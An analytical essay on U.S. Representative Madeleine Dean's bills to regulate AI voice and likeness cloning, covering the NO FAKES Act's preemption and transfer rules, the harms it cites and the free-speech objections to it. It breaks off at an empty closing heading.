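# Madeleine Dean's case for a federal law against AI voice and likeness cloning

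## Dean's bills and the gap in federal law

Madeleine Dean is a Democratic U.S. representative from Pennsylvania who has sat on the House Judiciary Committee. An attorney and professor, she served four terms in the Pennsylvania House before joining Congress. Since January 2024, she and María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, have led a series of House bills that would let people control AI-made copies of their voice and face. Congress has not enacted any of them, though it did pass a narrower bill on sexual images that Dean also co-led.

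A deepfake is an image, video or recording, made or altered by AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. The bills use the term "digital replica" instead. The U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026), the current version of the main bill, defines this as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as one individual's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers performances the person never gave and genuine recordings whose fundamental character has been altered. It excludes sampling, remixing and remastering done with the copyright holder's permission. It applies whether or not the person consented, so an AI double that an actor licenses a studio to build is also a digital replica, though a lawful one.

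### What existing law covers

Copyright protects a recording, meaning a particular set of sounds fixed in a file or on a disc, but not the voice that made them. Under section 114 of the Copyright Act, the owner of a sound recording cannot stop another person from recording different sounds, however closely they imitate the original. A record company can therefore sue a website that uploads a singer's track, but it has no copyright in the singer's voice when software imitates that voice in a new song. Copyright does not protect a person's face either, and the copyright in a photograph of it usually belongs to the photographer.

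The singer can turn to the right of publicity, which in many states lets people control certain uses, mainly commercial ones, of their name, image or voice. There is no federal equivalent, as the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman (2026) notes in its summary of the House bill, and state laws vary. According to Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, some state statutes mainly cover performers, celebrities or the dead, while others protect any identifiable individual against an unauthorized replica. A high school student may therefore have a weaker claim in one state than in another. The U.S. Copyright Office reviewed the same body of law in July 2024, found it narrow and inconsistent, and recommended a federal statute, according to the encyclopedia article *No Fakes Act*.

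Federal trademark law already covers some fake endorsements, and since May 2025 a federal statute has covered sexual deepfakes. Nearly all other voice and likeness cloning still lacks a dedicated federal law, including cloned songs, invented speeches, and nonsexual fake videos that humiliate someone.

### The bills, 2024 to 2026

| Date | Bill | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | No AI FRAUD Act | Create a property right in every person's voice and likeness | Lapsed in January 2025 |
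| September 12, 2024 | NO FAKES Act, first House version | Create a federal right over digital replicas of oneself | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| April 9, 2025 | NO FAKES Act, second version | Same right, reintroduced in the new Congress | Gave way to the 2026 version |
| May 19, 2025 (signed) | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Ban publishing nonconsensual intimate imagery, and make platforms remove it within 48 hours of a report | Law; the House vote was 409 to 2 |
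| January 22, 2026 | TRAIN Act | Let copyright owners find out whether their works trained an AI model | Not enacted |
| May 20, 2026 | NO FAKES Act, revised | Same right, with a procedure for contesting removals and an exemption for libraries | Cleared a Senate committee; stalled on the Senate floor |

Dean's role differs from bill to bill. Salazar formally sponsored the No AI FRAUD Act and the House version of the NO FAKES Act, with Dean as the first-named cosponsor of both. LegiScan's *No AI FRAUD Act* (2024) shows that the first bill went to the House Judiciary Committee the day Salazar introduced it and advanced no further. Its successor, the NO FAKES Act, returned in April 2025 with the same four lead senators and two House leads, whom Akin's *Lawmakers Reintroduce NO FAKES Act* (2025) lists. Dean introduced the TRAIN Act herself, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

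The release for that bill from Rep. Madeleine Dean's office refers in unsigned text to "her TAKE IT DOWN Act", but the credit is at least shared with Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who led the Senate version and also presents the law as his own. Cruz is now the main obstacle to the NO FAKES Act.

The TRAIN Act also differs somewhat from the other bills in that it concerns the copyrighted work used to train AI systems, while the NO FAKES Act concerns the copies of people those systems produce. The TRAIN Act borrows its method from the legal process for identifying internet pirates. A singer could need both bills, but the rights involved are different and often belong to different people.

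### "Must catch up"

Dean defends nearly all of these bills by arguing that the law has fallen behind the technology, but she did not make this argument at the start. Her statement in the Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar's *Salazar Introduces the No AI Fraud Act* (2024) is about giving all Americans "the tools to protect their digital personas" and preventing harassment, bullying and abuse. It was Salazar who said there was a gap in the law, and the phrase "vital need for federal law" appears in the unsigned text.

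Eight months later, Dean said, "As AI's prevalence grows, federal law must catch up", in the Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar's *Salazar Introduces the NO FAKES Act* (2024). An undated statement on the site Capitol Releases, probably from the April 2025 reintroduction, contains the same sentence. The wording for the TRAIN Act in January 2026 was "our laws must catch up", tied to the dignity of artists and the authenticity of their work. In the May 2026 release from the Office of Rep. Madeleine Dean, it was "Congress must catch up with common sense, common ground regulations".

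Dean's wording thus changes from saying that federal law is behind, to "our laws", to Congress. Naming Congress was fair by May 2026, since it had been considering some version of the NO FAKES Act for most of two years. There is little reason to read much more into the change, because most of the May 2026 statement is the September 2024 statement rearranged, and Salazar used "our laws must catch up" in the same release, which suggests a shared talking point. Curiously, Dean's list of what the bill would do now puts defending against sexually explicit deepfakes before safeguarding human creativity, reversing the earlier order, although Congress had by then legislated on such images.

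Copyright alone is enough to show that the law lags behind technology, but this premise supports Dean's case less than her repetition of it suggests. A lag is a reason to legislate about almost any new technology, and Dean has used it to argue for two quite different rights. It also doesn't show that Congress, rather than the states, should act. Some states had already started. Tennessee passed its ELVIS Act, which protects every individual's voice and likeness, in 2024, and the NO FAKES Act takes cues from it, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) points out. The other forty-nine states could also pass such laws, so the case for a federal law needs a further argument.

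### Why a federal law, and what happens to state law

Dean says in several releases that people should have a "clear, federal right". The case for making that right federal appears mostly in the releases' unsigned text. In January 2024 that text described state laws as inconsistent and in some cases "not enough". In September 2024 it included a promise of "a nationwide solution to a patchwork of state laws". Dean's quotes in the releases from January and September 2024 and January and May 2026 do not mention state law.

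Two arguments here support different kinds of federal law. The coverage argument is that a person in a state with a weak law, or none, should have some remedy, which requires only a federal minimum. The uniformity argument is that everyone, including the companies that must comply, should face one rule. For that, federal law would have to displace state law on the same matter, which is called preemption.

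The No AI FRAUD Act would have added federal protection without replacing state law. Clause (g) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Artificial Intelligence Fake Replicas And Unauthorized Duplications Act of 2024* (2024), headed "No Preemption", would have preserved every right people held under any other law on name, voice or likeness. States could have kept stronger statutes or passed new ones.

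The 2026 bill starts from the opposite end. It would displace any state cause of action (a legal ground on which a person can sue) that protects voice and likeness in connection with a digital replica "in an expressive work". Then come the exceptions, which are large:

- causes of action regarding a digital replica that existed in state statutes or common law on January 2, 2025;
- causes of action under state statutes specifically on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whatever their date;
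- causes of action that existed on January 2, 2025, against distributing a product or service capable of making replicas.

Tennessee would keep its ELVIS Act, the example that the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) gives. A state that passed a near copy in the summer of 2025, or in 2028, would lose the part that lets people sue over expressive works. The sponsors' summary in the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) says the bill would preempt "future state laws", which is slightly inaccurate because the cut-off also covers laws that states have passed since January 2025. The clause is the same in substance in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the rewrite that Blackburn and Senator Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who sponsors the bill, prepared for committee.

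The bill's definitions do not include "expressive work", so courts would have to decide how far state claims over a plain advertisement survive. They would also have to decide which common law was "in existence" on a given day, which is hard to pin down because judges develop it case by case, and what happens when a state amends an old statute.

The bill would do rather little to make the law uniform. It would set a federal minimum for everyone and stop most new state lawsuits of this kind, but it would leave the state laws of early January 2025 in place with all their differences. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, complained to Roll Call that the bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised". NetChoice also opposes the bill on other grounds, and its members would gain from a single rule, but the bill's text supports this complaint. Dean's May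 2026 release repeats the September 2024 list of the bill's aims almost word for word but omits the promise about the patchwork of state laws, which makes the newer list more accurate.

The coverage argument is much stronger, and a legal point that Dean does not make in these releases supports it. Section 230 of the Communications Act shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property law. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether that exception covers a state right of publicity. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limited the exception to federal intellectual property in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* in 2007, while the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, let a Philadelphia newscaster's claim against Facebook go ahead in 2021. No state legislature can resolve that split, but Congress can. Both the No AI FRAUD Act and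 the NO FAKES Act would avoid the problem by classifying the new federal right as intellectual property for this purpose. This is probably the best reason for a federal remedy, and it does not require preempting state law.

It is unclear whether Dean wants Congress to limit state AI laws more generally. In 2025 a deal to block states from regulating AI for five years collapsed during negotiations over the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican budget law. In June 2026 Blackburn, who says America needs "one set of rules for AI", was negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine the NO FAKES Act, children's online safety rules and preemption of some state AI laws. Dean's support for a bill that preempts one kind of state lawsuit is weak evidence of how she would vote on a package with broader preemption.

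### Where the NO FAKES Act stands

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, calls the approval unanimous. It was a voice vote, which leaves no record of individual positions, and Roll Call reported that four senators, three Republicans and one Democrat, voiced concerns, mostly about free speech, before letting the bill through. According to the tracking service BillTrack50 (2026), the bill went onto the Senate's calendar on June 24, making it eligible for a floor vote.

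On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the formal vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, says that Cruz had voted for the bill in committee but now argued that it was not ready, citing its effect on satire and political images. He offered to keep working on it with Blackburn. Coons answered that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". A bill can still pass after such an objection, but the Senate's leaders would have to give it floor time, which is scarce at the end of a Congress.

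The bill had moved less in the House, where Dean could do the most for it. As of August 2026, BillTrack50 listed its last action as its referral to the House Judiciary Committee on May 20, the day Salazar introduced it. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, as the 2024 versions did, and its House supporters will have to introduce it a fourth time.

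## The harms Dean cites: artists, students and the public

Dean gave her fullest account of the harms behind her bills on February 2, 2024, at a hearing of the House Judiciary subcommittee on intellectual property in Los Angeles. She told the witnesses that she came to the subject as a mother and grandmother worried about women and children, and as an author who had published a book with one of her sons. In the transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), she names three "growing pains" of the technology. The first was that realistic deepfakes could deceive the public and erode people's faith in real evidence. The second was sexual deepfakes, which ranged from revenge porn to child pornography. The third, which she thought was perhaps the most pertinent that day, was that human creators might become unable to make a living.

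The evidence for these harms is very uneven, and existing law deals with some of them better than others. Christopher Mohr, president of the Software and Information Industry Association, told the same hearing that "not all identity-based harms are the same". He thought existing law already dealt with false celebrity endorsements, but that Congress needed to act on sexual deepfakes. His group's members include platforms, so it had an interest in keeping any new law narrow. But the distinction is fair, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 follows it.

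### The incidents in the No AI FRAUD Act

The No AI FRAUD Act, whose text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, opens with six findings. These are the joint text of the bill's five sponsors, so Dean endorsed them but might have chosen different incidents on her own.

| Date given | Finding | Figure given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | "Heart on My Sleeve", a song imitating the voices of Drake and The Weeknd | Reportedly more than 11 million views |
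| October 2023 | A dental plan advertisement with Tom Hanks's face, which Hanks had not endorsed | None |
| October 16 to 20, 2023 | Fake intimate images of high school girls in Westfield, New Jersey | None |
| Fall 2023 | "Demo #5: nostalgia", a song imitating Justin Bieber, Daddy Yankee and Bad Bunny | Reportedly 22 million views on TikTok and 1.2 million on YouTube |
| As of October 2020 | Fake nude images of women, from a Department of Homeland Security report | More than 100,000 |
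| None | Pew Research Center survey on made-up or altered videos | About 63 percent of Americans say they create confusion about basic facts |

Westfield is the only specific incident here whose victims were not famous, and the bill does not give the number of girls affected. The large view counts show how widely a song spread, but they don't measure what the imitated singers lost. The Pew figure measures opinion about any doctored video, whether or not it was made with AI. Only the Homeland Security figure counts actual fakes, and it was more than three years old when Salazar introduced the bill, so it was presumably far too low by then.

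The sponsors ranked the harms in a later clause. A sexually explicit replica would have counted as harm automatically. For any other replica, the affected person would have had to show harm such as financial injury, severe emotional distress or a likelihood of deceiving the public, and a court would then have weighed that harm against the work's value as expression. No one would have been liable for a replica that caused only negligible harm.

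### Artists' reputations and income

Lainey Wilson, a country singer, gave the Los Angeles hearing's most detailed account of a deepfake. She testified for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators' organizations that supported the bill. Dean asked when she had first learned of the fakes and how it had felt. Wilson said she was scrolling through Facebook the previous summer when she found an advertisement claiming she had lost 70 pounds with weight-loss gummies. She had lost a little weight, probably from playing about 180 shows in a year, and the advertisement hurt her feelings. Her team got it removed, but another appeared, and eventually they could not keep up. Members of her crew asked her about the gummies.

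Dean, who used to teach writing at a university, replied that the word "plagiarist" comes from a word for a kidnapper, "so, in some ways some part of you was kidnapped". Wilson agreed. Dean was describing the fake as something done to a person, much as Wilson had in her opening statement, when she called it a "gut punch" and a threat to a person's dignity. Wilson worried mostly about her reputation, especially among the children who follow her.

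This is good evidence that fake endorsements distress performers and fool people who know them well, but weaker evidence of a gap in the law. Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the hearing, pointed out right after Dean's questions that the Federal Trade Commission is supposed to police deceptive advertising. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor, testified that Wilson could already sue and win. Wilson's trouble was that the advertisements came back faster than anyone could remove them, and a new right to sue would not change that much by itself.

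Cloned songs make a better case for the bill. Henry Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that Drake's label could use copyright law's takedown procedure against "Heart on My Sleeve" only because the song copied a small piece of a real Drake recording. Harvey Mason Jr., the head of the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, confirmed this. Anyone making a similar song could avoid such a takedown by leaving out the copied recording.

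Neither Wilson nor Mason put a figure on lost earnings, and Dean did not ask for one. When she asked Mason about his hopes and fears, he said he feared that AI would damage artists' careers and mislead listeners. Dean then put two news articles in the record. One was a Billboard article about Nicki Minaj, Cardi B and other musicians who backed the bill. Dean said it listed more than 300 artists, including the estate of Johnny Cash. The number of signatures shows how worried the industry was, but it doesn't measure how much money its members had lost.

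Income that artists lose to clones would also be hard to separate from income they lose to AI music in general. A cheap AI-made song that resembles nobody in particular can take work from a session singer, and neither the No AI FRAUD Act nor the NO FAKES Act would give that singer a claim. Dean told Wilson that the law must protect against "AI-generated composition that steals our humanity", a much broader complaint than either bill could address.

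The same subcommittee returned to digital replicas on June 30, 2026, at a hearing that the House Judiciary Committee's announcement, *A Midlife Crisis* (2026), said would also cover piracy and counterfeiting. Dean probably took no part. Her office's *Rep Dean Committee* lists her committees as Appropriations and Foreign Affairs, and the Copyright Alliance's *Hearing Confirms Congress is Moving Ahead with Legislation to Protect Creators* names a dozen members who spoke but does not mention her. Sean Astin, the actor who leads the union SAG-AFTRA, made the case for performers. IPWatchdog's *House IP Subcommittee, Witnesses Urge Action on Site Blocking Mechanism, NO FAKES* (2026) quotes him as saying that members have "almost no ability to protect themselves". *Testimony of Sean Astin* ties the issue to the livelihoods of the 160,000 people he represents, a figure that counts all the union's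 members, whether or not they have been cloned.

### Sexual deepfakes of women and girls

The other article Dean put in the record, *Taylor Swift and No AI Fraud Act* (Sarnoff, 2024), covered the sexual deepfakes of the singer that spread across social media in January 2024. The ABC News article reported that a single post on X had drawn more than 47 million views before the platform suspended the account. Dean cited the number at the hearing and added that "we can't even quantify the harm".

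Dean said in the article that if this could happen to someone as famous as Swift, it was "unimaginable to think how helpless other vulnerable women and children must also feel". Fame makes a person a likelier target for strangers, so Swift's case is weak evidence of how often other women suffer the same thing. Dean's argument is much stronger as a point about remedies, because a high school student could expect far less help than Swift received. According to Sarnoff, X temporarily blocked all searches for Swift's name, and the White House press secretary said the administration was alarmed. Even so, the images kept spreading on other sites.

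Dean returned to the subject when she helped introduce the TAKE IT DOWN Act. She said that explicit deepfakes and other nonconsensual intimate images "often devastate girls and women", according to Glenside Local's *Rep. Dean helps introduce ‘Take It Down’ Act to address internet deepfakes*. When the House passed the bill in April 2025, she said in a statement published by Senator Amy Klobuchar's office that making a deepfake or sharing someone's intimate images takes "only minutes", while the effects last and "devastate" the victims. This contrast between effort and damage is probably her best argument about this harm, because it explains why deepfakes, which once took some skill to make, have reached schools. Her argument, like the law, covers real images as well as fake ones.

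Her speech in the House that day contains the only prevalence figure in these statements. In the Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites* (2025), Dean says that 15 percent of high school students reported hearing about sexual deepfakes of kids at their schools during the 2023–2024 school year. She does not name the survey or its sample. Hearing about a deepfake is also very different from being in one. A single incident at a school of a thousand students could lead hundreds of them to answer yes, while a girl who never learns that a classmate made such an image of her would not be counted. The figure therefore suggests that these incidents are fairly widespread among schools, but it doesn't measure how many students are victims.

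After giving the figure, Dean described the death of Jack Sullivan, a 20-year-old college student from her hometown. Two men posing as a woman on Instagram threatened to post intimate images of him unless he paid. He paid until he could no longer meet their demands, and then took his own life. Dean began the story with "It happened to one of my hometown constituents", directly after her sentence on deepfakes, but nothing in her account suggests that the men used AI. The case is relevant to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which also punishes threats to publish real images, but it does not support the NO FAKES Act, because a genuine photograph is not a digital replica.

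Two school cases in Pennsylvania would have suited her argument better, although Dean does not seem to have spoken publicly about either. In one, students at Lancaster Country Day School used AI to make more than 300 nude images of their classmates, according to PublicSource. Fortune's *AI porn scandal targeting underage girls rocks Pennsylvania school* (2025) put the number of girls in the dozens. State Senator Tracy Pennycuick told PublicSource that the district attorney was telling lawmakers this was not illegal, because the relevant laws predated the technology. Pennsylvania then changed them. In *Accountability is key to keeping our children safe*, Pennsylvania House Speaker Joanna McClinton and state Attorney General Dave Sunday list state laws from 2024 and 2025 that cover sexual deepfakes distributed to harass someone, and forged likenesses made to defraud or injure.

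The second case, at Radnor High School in Delaware County, shows how hard it is to count victims. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* reports that five girls were targets. On January 16, 2026, officials told the school community that a student had used an app to make photos of other students appear to dance, and that law enforcement had received no evidence of "anything inappropriate". A week later the police said they had charged a juvenile with harassment, after investigating the possible use of AI to make sexualized images of "numerous juveniles". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the police told parents they had not subpoenaed the app or any social media company, which made it impossible to know what the student had created. If investigators don't seek such evidence, incidents like this one will be missing from official figures or be counted only as harassment.

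Not everyone agrees that schools need a new federal law. In *What a Proposed Ban on AI-Assisted ‘Deep Fakes’ Would Mean for Cyberbullying*, Klein (2024) interviewed Amelia Vance, who runs a student privacy nonprofit. Vance welcomed the bills and thought they might deter some 12-year-olds, but said schools could already discipline students and call in the police under state cyberbullying laws. The Lancaster case suggests she was too confident about state law, at least in Pennsylvania at the time. Pennsylvania and Congress have both acted since then, so for a student in Radnor today, the NO FAKES Act would mainly add a right to sue.

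### Deception and bullying of ordinary people

In January 2024 Dean said that, by shielding people's images and voices, the No AI FRAUD Act "prevents artificial intelligence from being used for harassment ...". "Prevents" is too strong, because the bill would have let people sue after the fact, and the threat of damages may not deter a teenager from making a fake video of a classmate. But Dean was right to include bullying that isn't sexual, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover it and the victims have no record label or trademark to rely on.

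This is also the harm with the least evidence. K-12 Dive mentions a high school staff member in Maryland who allegedly circulated a misleading audio clip of a principal. The example is useful because a fake recording of a few sentences could end a teacher's career, but it is a single case. The bill's findings include no incident of this kind, and Dean did not describe one at the hearing.

Fraud with cloned voices is the other main threat to the general public. Johnson and Wilson, not Dean, raised it in Los Angeles. Wilson spoke of elderly people who hand over their savings after hearing "a vocal clone of their grandchild in trouble", and Johnson said that such fraud was no longer a law school hypothetical. Neither gave a number, and reliable numbers would be hard to collect because victims often can't tell whether the voice on the phone was a clone or a competent impression.

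The No AI FRAUD Act might not have applied to the person who called the grandparent. It covered recorded voice replicas and, in most readings, only those made available to the public, so it probably would not have covered a live, private call. A company offering a tool mainly for cloning particular people's voices could have been liable. Fraud was already a crime, and the usual difficulty is finding the caller.

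The bills are much better suited to public scams. In *Celebrity AI deepfakes are flooding the internet*, Gold reported for CNN on a scam that imitated the voices of Steve Harvey, Taylor Swift and Joe Rogan to promise people money from the government. The scam harms Harvey, who loses control of his voice, as well as his listeners, who may lose their savings. The NO FAKES Act would give Harvey the claim over his voice, but a listener who believed the recording would still have to rely on fraud and consumer law.

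Polls about deepfakes mostly measure worry. In an endorsement included in the May 2026 release from Representative Madeleine Dean's office, the RIAA, the record labels' trade group, says that 92 percent of Americans are concerned about the effects of deepfakes. That concern helps to explain why the NO FAKES Act has supporters in both parties, but it doesn't show how many people have actually been impersonated. For nonsexual fakes of ordinary people, where the bill would change the law most, that count is the evidence Dean most needs to support her case.

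## Consent, dignity and property in one's own voice and face

Dean's case does not depend entirely on counting victims. If people have a right over their own voice and face, then anyone who copies them without permission does wrong, even when nobody can put a figure on the loss. Her statements are too short to set this argument out in full, but together they come to something like this:

1. A person's voice and likeness belong to that person.
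2. Copying them without consent injures the person's privacy, safety and dignity.
3. Every person, famous or not, should therefore have a federal right to control such copies.

According to a May 2026 release from her office, Dean wants to grant "every person" a right to control replicas of "their own voice and likeness". She also comes close to saying that people own their voice and likeness. The House Judiciary Committee transcript of the Los Angeles hearing records her hope "to give a property right for voice and likeness". Salazar, not Dean, used the blunter phrase "you own your identity".

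Dean says that Congress must preserve the "privacy, safety, and dignity of all Americans", but she does not explain how copying a person's voice or likeness damages these things, or whether every unauthorized copy does. She doesn't mention consent in that statement or at the hearing. She comes closest to doing so in her written follow-up to Jennifer Rothman, the law professor who testified there. *Questions for the Record from Rep. Dean for Ms. Jennifer Rothman* (Dean, 2024) refers to people whose voice and likeness others use "without their permission".

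The ownership premise supports a broader law than injury alone would. If the case rested only on injury, Congress could ban sexual and fraudulent copies and allow the rest, but an owner can object even to a flattering copy. The bills have moved toward ownership over time. The No AI FRAUD Act would have excused negligible harm, while the NO FAKES Act excuses only a "fleeting or negligible" use, so a harmless clone with a leading role in a film could still violate it.

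### What consent, dignity and property mean here

Consent is a person's permission for a particular use of their voice or face. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which prints both the May bill and the version the Judiciary Committee reported in June, requires permission to release a replica to the public but not to make one. That permission must come from the "right holder", who is usually the person but can be an heir or a company whose license lets it approve uses. The law could therefore treat a use as authorized even if the person whose voice or face was copied never knew about it.

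Dignity is harder to define, and neither bill uses the word. In this debate it means roughly a person's claim not to be used as material for someone else's purposes, and not to appear to say or do things they never said or did. Rothman (2024), in *Statement of Jennifer E. Rothman*, gives an early example. In 1900 a young woman named Abigail Roberson, who had sat for a photograph for her own use, found her face on 25,000 advertisements for flour. She sued and eventually lost, and New York then passed one of the country's first privacy laws. Roberson wasn't famous, so a lost fee was hardly the main wrong. Nobody can buy or inherit another person's dignity, so a claim like hers normally stays with the person who was wronged.

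A property right lets its owner exclude others, and usually also license the thing, sell it or leave it in a will. Intellectual property applies this to intangible things such as songs and inventions. Darrell Issa, the hearing's chairman, called copyright and trademark "inducements", meaning that they exist to reward people for creating. That reasoning doesn't fit a face very well, because people don't create their faces for a reward. It fits a trained singing voice better. In *Copyrighting People*, Rothman (2025) questions whether copyright is the best frame for voice clones and deepfakes. The intellectual property label does have a practical use, however, in getting around Section 230.

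Dean's case mixes dignity and property. Her "kidnapped" remark to Lainey Wilson described an injury to a person, but she asked for a property right as the remedy. These ideas are compatible if the property right exists only to protect the person and the person can't lose it. The two bills differ most on whether the person can lose that right.

### The right in the two bills

| | No AI FRAUD Act, January 2024 | NO FAKES Act, June 2026 committee text |
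|---|---|---|
| Can a living person sell the right? | Yes; it is "freely transferable" | No, and creditors and courts cannot take it |
| Longest license for an adult | No limit | 10 years |
| Conditions on the contract | In writing, with a lawyer representing the person | In writing, signed by the person, with a "reasonably specific description" of the uses |
| Under 18 | A court must approve | A court must approve; 5 years at most, ending at 18 |
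| Union contract covering replicas | Replaces the conditions on contracts | Replaces the conditions and the time limits |
| After death | 10 years, then until two years pass without commercial use or every holder has died | 10 years, then 5-year renewals while in public use, up to 70 years |

Although stricter in some ways, the later bill drops the No AI FRAUD Act's requirement for a lawyer, so a 19-year-old could license a voice clone without one. That requirement applied to agreements for using a replica in a new performance, but the text does not clearly extend it to an outright sale of the right.

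After death, the right in the NO FAKES Act becomes ordinary property that heirs could sell to anyone, though the unsigned text in Dean's May release describes this as an extension "for the families of individuals". The committee also made it easier for performers' estates to renew the right, because keeping an old recording on sale would now count as public use. The estate of Johnny Cash, who died in 2003, could hold the right until 2073 if it registered in time and showed recent use. The parents of a teenager who died without recording anything would have the right for ten years, and to keep it longer they would have to show that they were using their child's voice or face publicly.

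Ending protection sooner after death for people who never sold the use of their voice or likeness is difficult to justify as a matter of dignity. Rothman had advised Congress to leave rights after death for a separate bill. She argued that a lucrative market in dead celebrities' voices and likenesses would take work from living performers, whose livelihoods these bills are supposed to protect.

Living people do not all get quite the same right either. Under a clause that the committee added, someone who publishes a replica that resembles a real person by coincidence is not liable if the person it resembles lacks public recognition, or if that person's likeness has no commercial value. The exclusion does not apply to a star's claim, though the star would still have to show that the publisher knew, or avoided knowing, that the replica was unauthorized. The clause is an exception to Dean's "every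 person", but a sensible one, because image generators constantly invent faces and some will look like real people.

### Rothman's objection

Rothman's main complaint about the 2024 bill was that it could take control away from the people it was meant to protect. She asked the subcommittee to imagine that Taylor Swift's first record label, Big Machine, had acquired permanent rights to her voice and likeness when she was young. The label could then release new songs in Swift's voice that she never wrote, and send a hologram of her on tour. The public would have no way of knowing that she hadn't approved them.

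Rothman added that the label could sue Swift for recording new songs herself. That is probably an overstatement, because the bill's liability clause covered digital replicas, and a song Swift actually sang would not normally be one. The rest of the example holds. Rothman thought the bill's safeguards would do little, because lawyers are expensive and beginners have little bargaining power. Wilson said "Oh, for sure" when Issa asked whether the people who first signed her would have wanted her to sign away a great many things.

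Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, took the opposite view. He asked why he shouldn't sell his voice to a robot and spend the money on a sailboat, and whether people own a voice they can't sell. Harvey Mason Jr. of the Recording Academy agreed that Gaetz should be free to sell it. But people can own something without being allowed to sell it. A person's kidney is theirs and nobody may take it, yet federal law forbids them to sell it. Rothman made the same comparison, and told Nathaniel Moran, one of the bill's sponsors, that she could accept a property right if people could not transfer it.

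Dean told the hearing that she didn't want lawmakers to give up because the subject was complicated and "we are worried about transferability", but she did not take a side on that question. In *House Subcommittee Sends Follow-Up Questions After AI Hearing*, Rothman (2024) notes that Issa later asked about freedom of contract. Dean's three questions instead pressed Rothman on the claim that existing state law already covers most deepfakes.

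Dean asked whether fake nudes of Swift would count as having a commercial purpose, which many state laws seem to require. The New York statute Rothman cites covers only advertising and trade, but she describes the general rule more broadly, as a ban on taking someone's identity for one's "own use or benefit". Dean also pointed out that the publicity laws of Tennessee and Rhode Island did not seem to cover voices. Tennessee added voices with its ELVIS Act the same year. She also asked what more platforms could do.

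The 2026 text meets much of Rothman's objection. Neither Big Machine nor a creditor in a bankruptcy could buy Swift's right, and no individual license could run for more than ten years. Record labels could still sue people who clone their artists, and Rothman had said this was possible without letting labels own the voice. Dean's public statements don't show whether she pushed for any of these changes.

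Rothman wanted a license to cover only specific performances, with the person keeping control over what the replica says and does. The bill does not go that far. It requires a "reasonably specific description" of the uses, which "new songs and promotional videos" might satisfy, and it gives the person no veto over a particular lyric. It also does not prevent a second ten-year license after the first. Its liability rules would not cover contracts signed before it becomes law. Henry Johnson worried at the hearing that companies would bury these licenses in terms of service, as they do with arbitration clauses. The signature requirement helps, but federal law recognizes electronic signatures, so a click might be enough.

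### The free speech objection

A right to control realistic depictions of oneself is also a right to stop others from publishing them. Christopher Mohr, the software industry's witness, told the hearing that courts would review such a law as a regulation of speech, so it would have to address a specific harm and leave "breathing space" for expressive works. Treating voice and likeness as property makes these requirements harder to meet, because the law would then also cover copies that do no harm.

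The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill outright. Trendacosta (2026), writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, says the bill would add "another layer of internet censorship" instead of targeting the real privacy harms. Cruz objected more narrowly on the Senate floor, citing satire and political images.

The sponsors' reply, in a summary from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, is that the bill excludes replicas "based on recognized First Amendment protections". They also point to the new procedure for contesting removals and the library exemption. The bill's exclusions cover:

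- news, public affairs and sports coverage, if the replica is its subject or materially relevant to it;
- documentary, historical and biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless the replica gives the false impression that the recording is authentic and the person took part;
- commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody;
- fleeting or negligible uses;
- advertisements for any of these, if the replica is relevant to the work.

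None of the exclusions applies to a replica that depicts sexually explicit conduct. The exclusion for documentaries also doesn't cover a cloned singing voice on a soundtrack unless the First Amendment itself protects that use.

This is more predictable than the case-by-case weighing in the No AI FRAUD Act, but it still leaves a lot to judges. Satire must be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", and the people being satirized tend to dispute both. A realistic video artwork that contains no satire or commentary might fit none of the categories, and its maker would then have to argue that the Constitution overrides the statute.

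Dean believes the law can protect speech and innovation as well as the person whose voice or face is cloned. She told the hearing that the 2024 bill was "not an attempt, in any way, to chill parody and satire". She said she loves both because they reveal "our humanity", which is also her reason for protecting artists. In a May 2026 release, she said Congress "must support technological innovation" while preserving privacy, safety and dignity. The release's promise about free speech is in its unsigned text, not in her quoted statement.

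The innovation part of her claim has decent support. The bill mostly limits liability for AI tools to products built or marketed for cloning particular people without permission, and OpenAI, IBM and YouTube have endorsed it. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would burden a small developer, but these three probably wouldn't have endorsed a bill that threatened ordinary AI products.

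Dean's good intentions toward satire are weaker support for the speech half of her case, because a law can discourage satire by making it expensive to defend. The rule that labeling a replica as unauthorized or AI-made is no defense seems particularly badly suited to satire. It makes sense for a cloned song or a sexual video, where the label doesn't undo the wrong, but a satirist may use a label so that nobody is fooled.

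### Three cases under the 2026 text

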